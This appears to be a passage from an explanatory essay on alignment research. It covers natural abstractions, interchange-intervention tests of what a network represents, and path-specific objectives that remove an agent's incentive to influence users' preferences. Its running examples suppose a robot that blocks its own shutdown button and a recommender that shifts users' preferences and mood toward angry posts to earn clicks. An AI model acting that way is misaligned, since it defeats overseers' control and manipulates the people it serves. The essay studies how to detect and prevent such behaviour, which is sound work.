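We also have reasons to expect an agent's model to contain natural latents in particular. A natural latent contains the least information that can explain the connection between two observations, which suits a system with limited capacity. It can also be recovered from either observation alone, which helps when the other is missing. But an exact natural latent exists only if the two observations have some feature in common and are otherwise unrelated.

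Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis can point out that people share a world and still disagree about how to describe it. A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* distinguishes the claim that some abstractions are useful from the claim that they are unique, and notes that competing schools of science count against uniqueness. The commenter still hopes that an AI system will learn enough useful abstractions to include ours. *Abstractions are not Natural* also argues against the hypothesis, and repeats much of an earlier post arguing that natural abstractions depend on the observer.

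Studies have found that language networks' categories partly match human ones. *Asking without Telling* (2020) let two early language networks, BERT and ELMo, sort words into categories of their own. Some categories were familiar, such as whether a name refers to a person. Others, such as a division between large and small numbers, didn't appear in the standard human labels. The Othello and taxi networks show the same mixture. A researcher can translate their variables into human terms, but only after noticing that the variables differ from the familiar ones.

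Christiano and colleagues worry more about messy differences, where no short explanation would capture part of a system's computation, than about a mismatch like the one between classical and quantum physics, which they don't expect. They wrote in 2021 that researchers could recognise some of the computations inside large language models but not many others.

The theorem can't settle this dispute. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's research, separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from the claim that a particular mathematical description captures them, and either could be true without the other. The evidence for convergence is also mostly about concepts that come up constantly in training. A robot's designer needs to know about one button, which may have appeared rarely or only alongside something else, so the designer has to test the particular network.

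### Swapping activity between two runs

An interchange intervention tests whether a network uses a proposed variable. Researchers run the network on one input, but replace part of its internal activity with the corresponding activity from a run on a different input. If the replaced part represents the variable, the output should change as if only that variable had changed.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which a network is given four objects and must answer whether the left and right pairs are both equal or both unequal. For the input A, A, B, C, the correct answer is no, because only the left pair is equal. The researchers suspect that the network first computes whether the left pair is equal and stores the result somewhere. To test this, they take the activity at that place from a run whose left pair is unequal and copy it into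 the run on A, A, B, C. If they are right, the network should now answer yes, because the stored result now marks the left pair as unequal, like the right pair.

They repeat this with many inputs and count how often the network's answer matches the prediction. This share is called the interchange intervention accuracy. A high score is evidence that the simpler description is a causal abstraction of the network, because interventions on the two give matching results.

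A network may spread one variable over many neurons, so copying the values of individual neurons can miss it. Distributed alignment search treats the activity of a layer as a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and learns a rotation of those axes. Researchers swap values along some of the rotated axes, rotate back, and let the network continue. They choose the rotation that gives the best match on one set of swaps and test it on another.

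A designer could use this on the robot that may have merged button shutdowns and door jams. The designer takes the activity thought to represent the type of interruption in a trip with a jam and copies it into a trip with a button shutdown. If the robot has separate variables for the two, its reward forecast should fall from 1 to 0. If it has merged them, it forecasts 0.5 for both, so the forecast doesn't change. But the forecast also wouldn't change if the designer had copied the wrong activity.

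### Mappings flexible enough to fit anything

A rotation is a linear mapping, meaning that it only takes weighted sums of the neurons' activity. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a limit, one can match any network to any algorithm that gives the same answers. The network must satisfy some further conditions, which they consider reasonable:

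- there are no more possible inputs than one could number off in a list, as with strings of text;
- every layer keeps enough information to identify the input;
- some activity in each layer would produce each possible output;
- the network has room to compute the algorithm's steps in order.

Since a layer's activity identifies the input, a flexible enough mapping can compute the proposed variable from that activity by itself. After a swap, it can set the layer to whatever activity makes the network produce the required output. The network only needs to preserve the input and be able to produce each answer.

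This is a serious problem when trying to tell apart agents that behave alike. One coffee robot left its button alone because it thought blocking it was useless, and another because it thought nobody would press it. With an unrestricted mapping, a designer could "find" either belief in either robot if the two acted alike on the inputs tested.

Sutter and colleagues also show that researchers can learn such mappings in practice. In one experiment, language models had to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The proposed variable was the order of the names. A flexible mapping reached 100% interchange accuracy on networks with random weights, which can't do the task. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer mapping gave a nearly perfect match at every stage, including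 before training. On the equality task, interchange accuracy for random networks was above 80%.

One reply is to allow only linear mappings. These came close to a perfect match only once the largest model was fully trained, and their scores roughly followed how well it could do the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. Some small networks trained to repeat sequences do. The Othello network seemed to as well, until Nanda and colleagues described its discs as the player's or the opponent's. A variable can therefore seem to be stored non-linearly because researchers are looking for the wrong variable.

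Sutter and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't cover linear mappings, but point out that conclusions drawn from these mappings depend on the assumption that networks store information linearly. They cite evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly. If the robot's network stores the button this way, a linear search could miss it and wrongly suggest that the robot has no variable for it. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so the mappings may have learned part of the task themselves.

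Based on the evidence so far, I think testing the mapping on new material is a better safeguard because it doesn't require knowing how the network stores information.

Sutter and colleagues fitted a flexible mapping to sentences with one set of names, but its accuracy was low on sentences with entirely different names. If the mapping had found a variable that the network really used for the order of names, it should have worked for any names. For a shutdown button, the designer could fit the mapping in one building and test it in another with a different button. The designer could also run the same search on an untrained copy of the network to see how much of the accuracy comes from the mapping itself.

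### Removing the incentive to change a user's preferences

Some safety methods need the designer's variable as an input. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes parts of the world, such as a user's political beliefs, as delicate if it is hard to write a good reward for them and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing them. Its method lets an agent affect the delicate variables but gives it no credit for anything it gains by doing so.

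Let **Z** be the delicate variables, ā a default action, and π the policy the agent expects to follow later. The agent chooses the action a that maximizes the expected value of

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}.$$

This objective is the utility of taking action a if the delicate variables took the values they would have had under the default action. In the graph that matches this objective, no path runs from the action to **Z**, so the path test rules out an instrumental control incentive on **Z**.

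For the coffee robot, let shutdown be the delicate variable and leaving the button alone be the default. Blocking the button scores 0.4, because the robot incurs the penalty and still stops on half of its trips. Leaving the button alone scores 0.5, so the robot does that.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route gives a reward of 1 and a short route gives 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent could barge them into a river. An ordinary agent barges them in. An agent that scores its plans as if the person stayed on the path takes the long route, though it takes the short one if the person falls in for some other reason.

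Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender earns a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often, and all users grow more interested in the topics they see. The simulation regularly replaces the worst recommenders with copies of the best, which favours those that make their users more predictable. The researchers treated preferences as delicate but loyalty as a fair goal. They scored each recommender as if preferences had stayed at their starting values, followed a simple rule, or developed under random recommendations.

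All three versions slowed the change in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and random recommendations were a slightly better baseline than the other two. Even a recommender that chose articles at random still changed preferences somewhat, and an accurate one changed them faster because it showed people the same topics more often. Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if its unintended effects on the delicate variables are harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability and consider hard to prove.

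The experimenters could hold preferences fixed because their simulation stored them in a table of numbers. On a real platform, somebody would have to find or estimate them. Farquhar and colleagues add that, beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't determine the effects their method needs, so the designer also needs a simulation or further assumptions.

A variable missing from the designer's graph can make the method fail. Suppose a recommender chooses between calm and angry posts. Angry posts lose it one click because some people dislike them. But they also change users' preferences, which brings five more clicks, and put users in an agitated mood, which brings another three. The designer's graph includes preferences but not mood.

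| What the score holds at its default value | Calm posts | Angry posts | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 10 | 17 | angry |
| preferences | 10 | 12 | angry |
| preferences and mood | 10 | 9 | calm |

With only preferences held fixed, the recommender still chooses angry posts for their effect on mood. The designer's graph correctly shows no incentive to change users' preferences, but as a side effect they change just as much as before.

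A missing variable causes this problem only if it affects the reward by a route that bypasses the variable the designer holds fixed. If mood affected clicks only by changing preferences, holding preferences fixed would remove mood's effect too. Angry posts would score 9, and the recommender would choose calm ones even though mood was missing from the designer's graph.

A missing variable can also spoil the estimate of the default preferences, because that estimate must not depend on anything the action affects. Suppose mood has no separate effect, and the designer estimates a user's default preferences from what the user's friends read, without realising that the recommended posts spread to those friends. Angry posts then change the estimate too, so the recommender gets credit for the five extra clicks, angry posts score 14, and the recommender again has an incentive to change the user's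 preferences.

A correct graph and score may not be enough if the recommender plans with its own variables. It might represent loyalty and preferences as a single variable, "engagement", because the two usually rose together in training. The score rewards only loyalty, but the recommender would learn an average value for engagement and could try to change preferences as if doing so were worth that average, much as the merged robot valued a door jam at 0.5.
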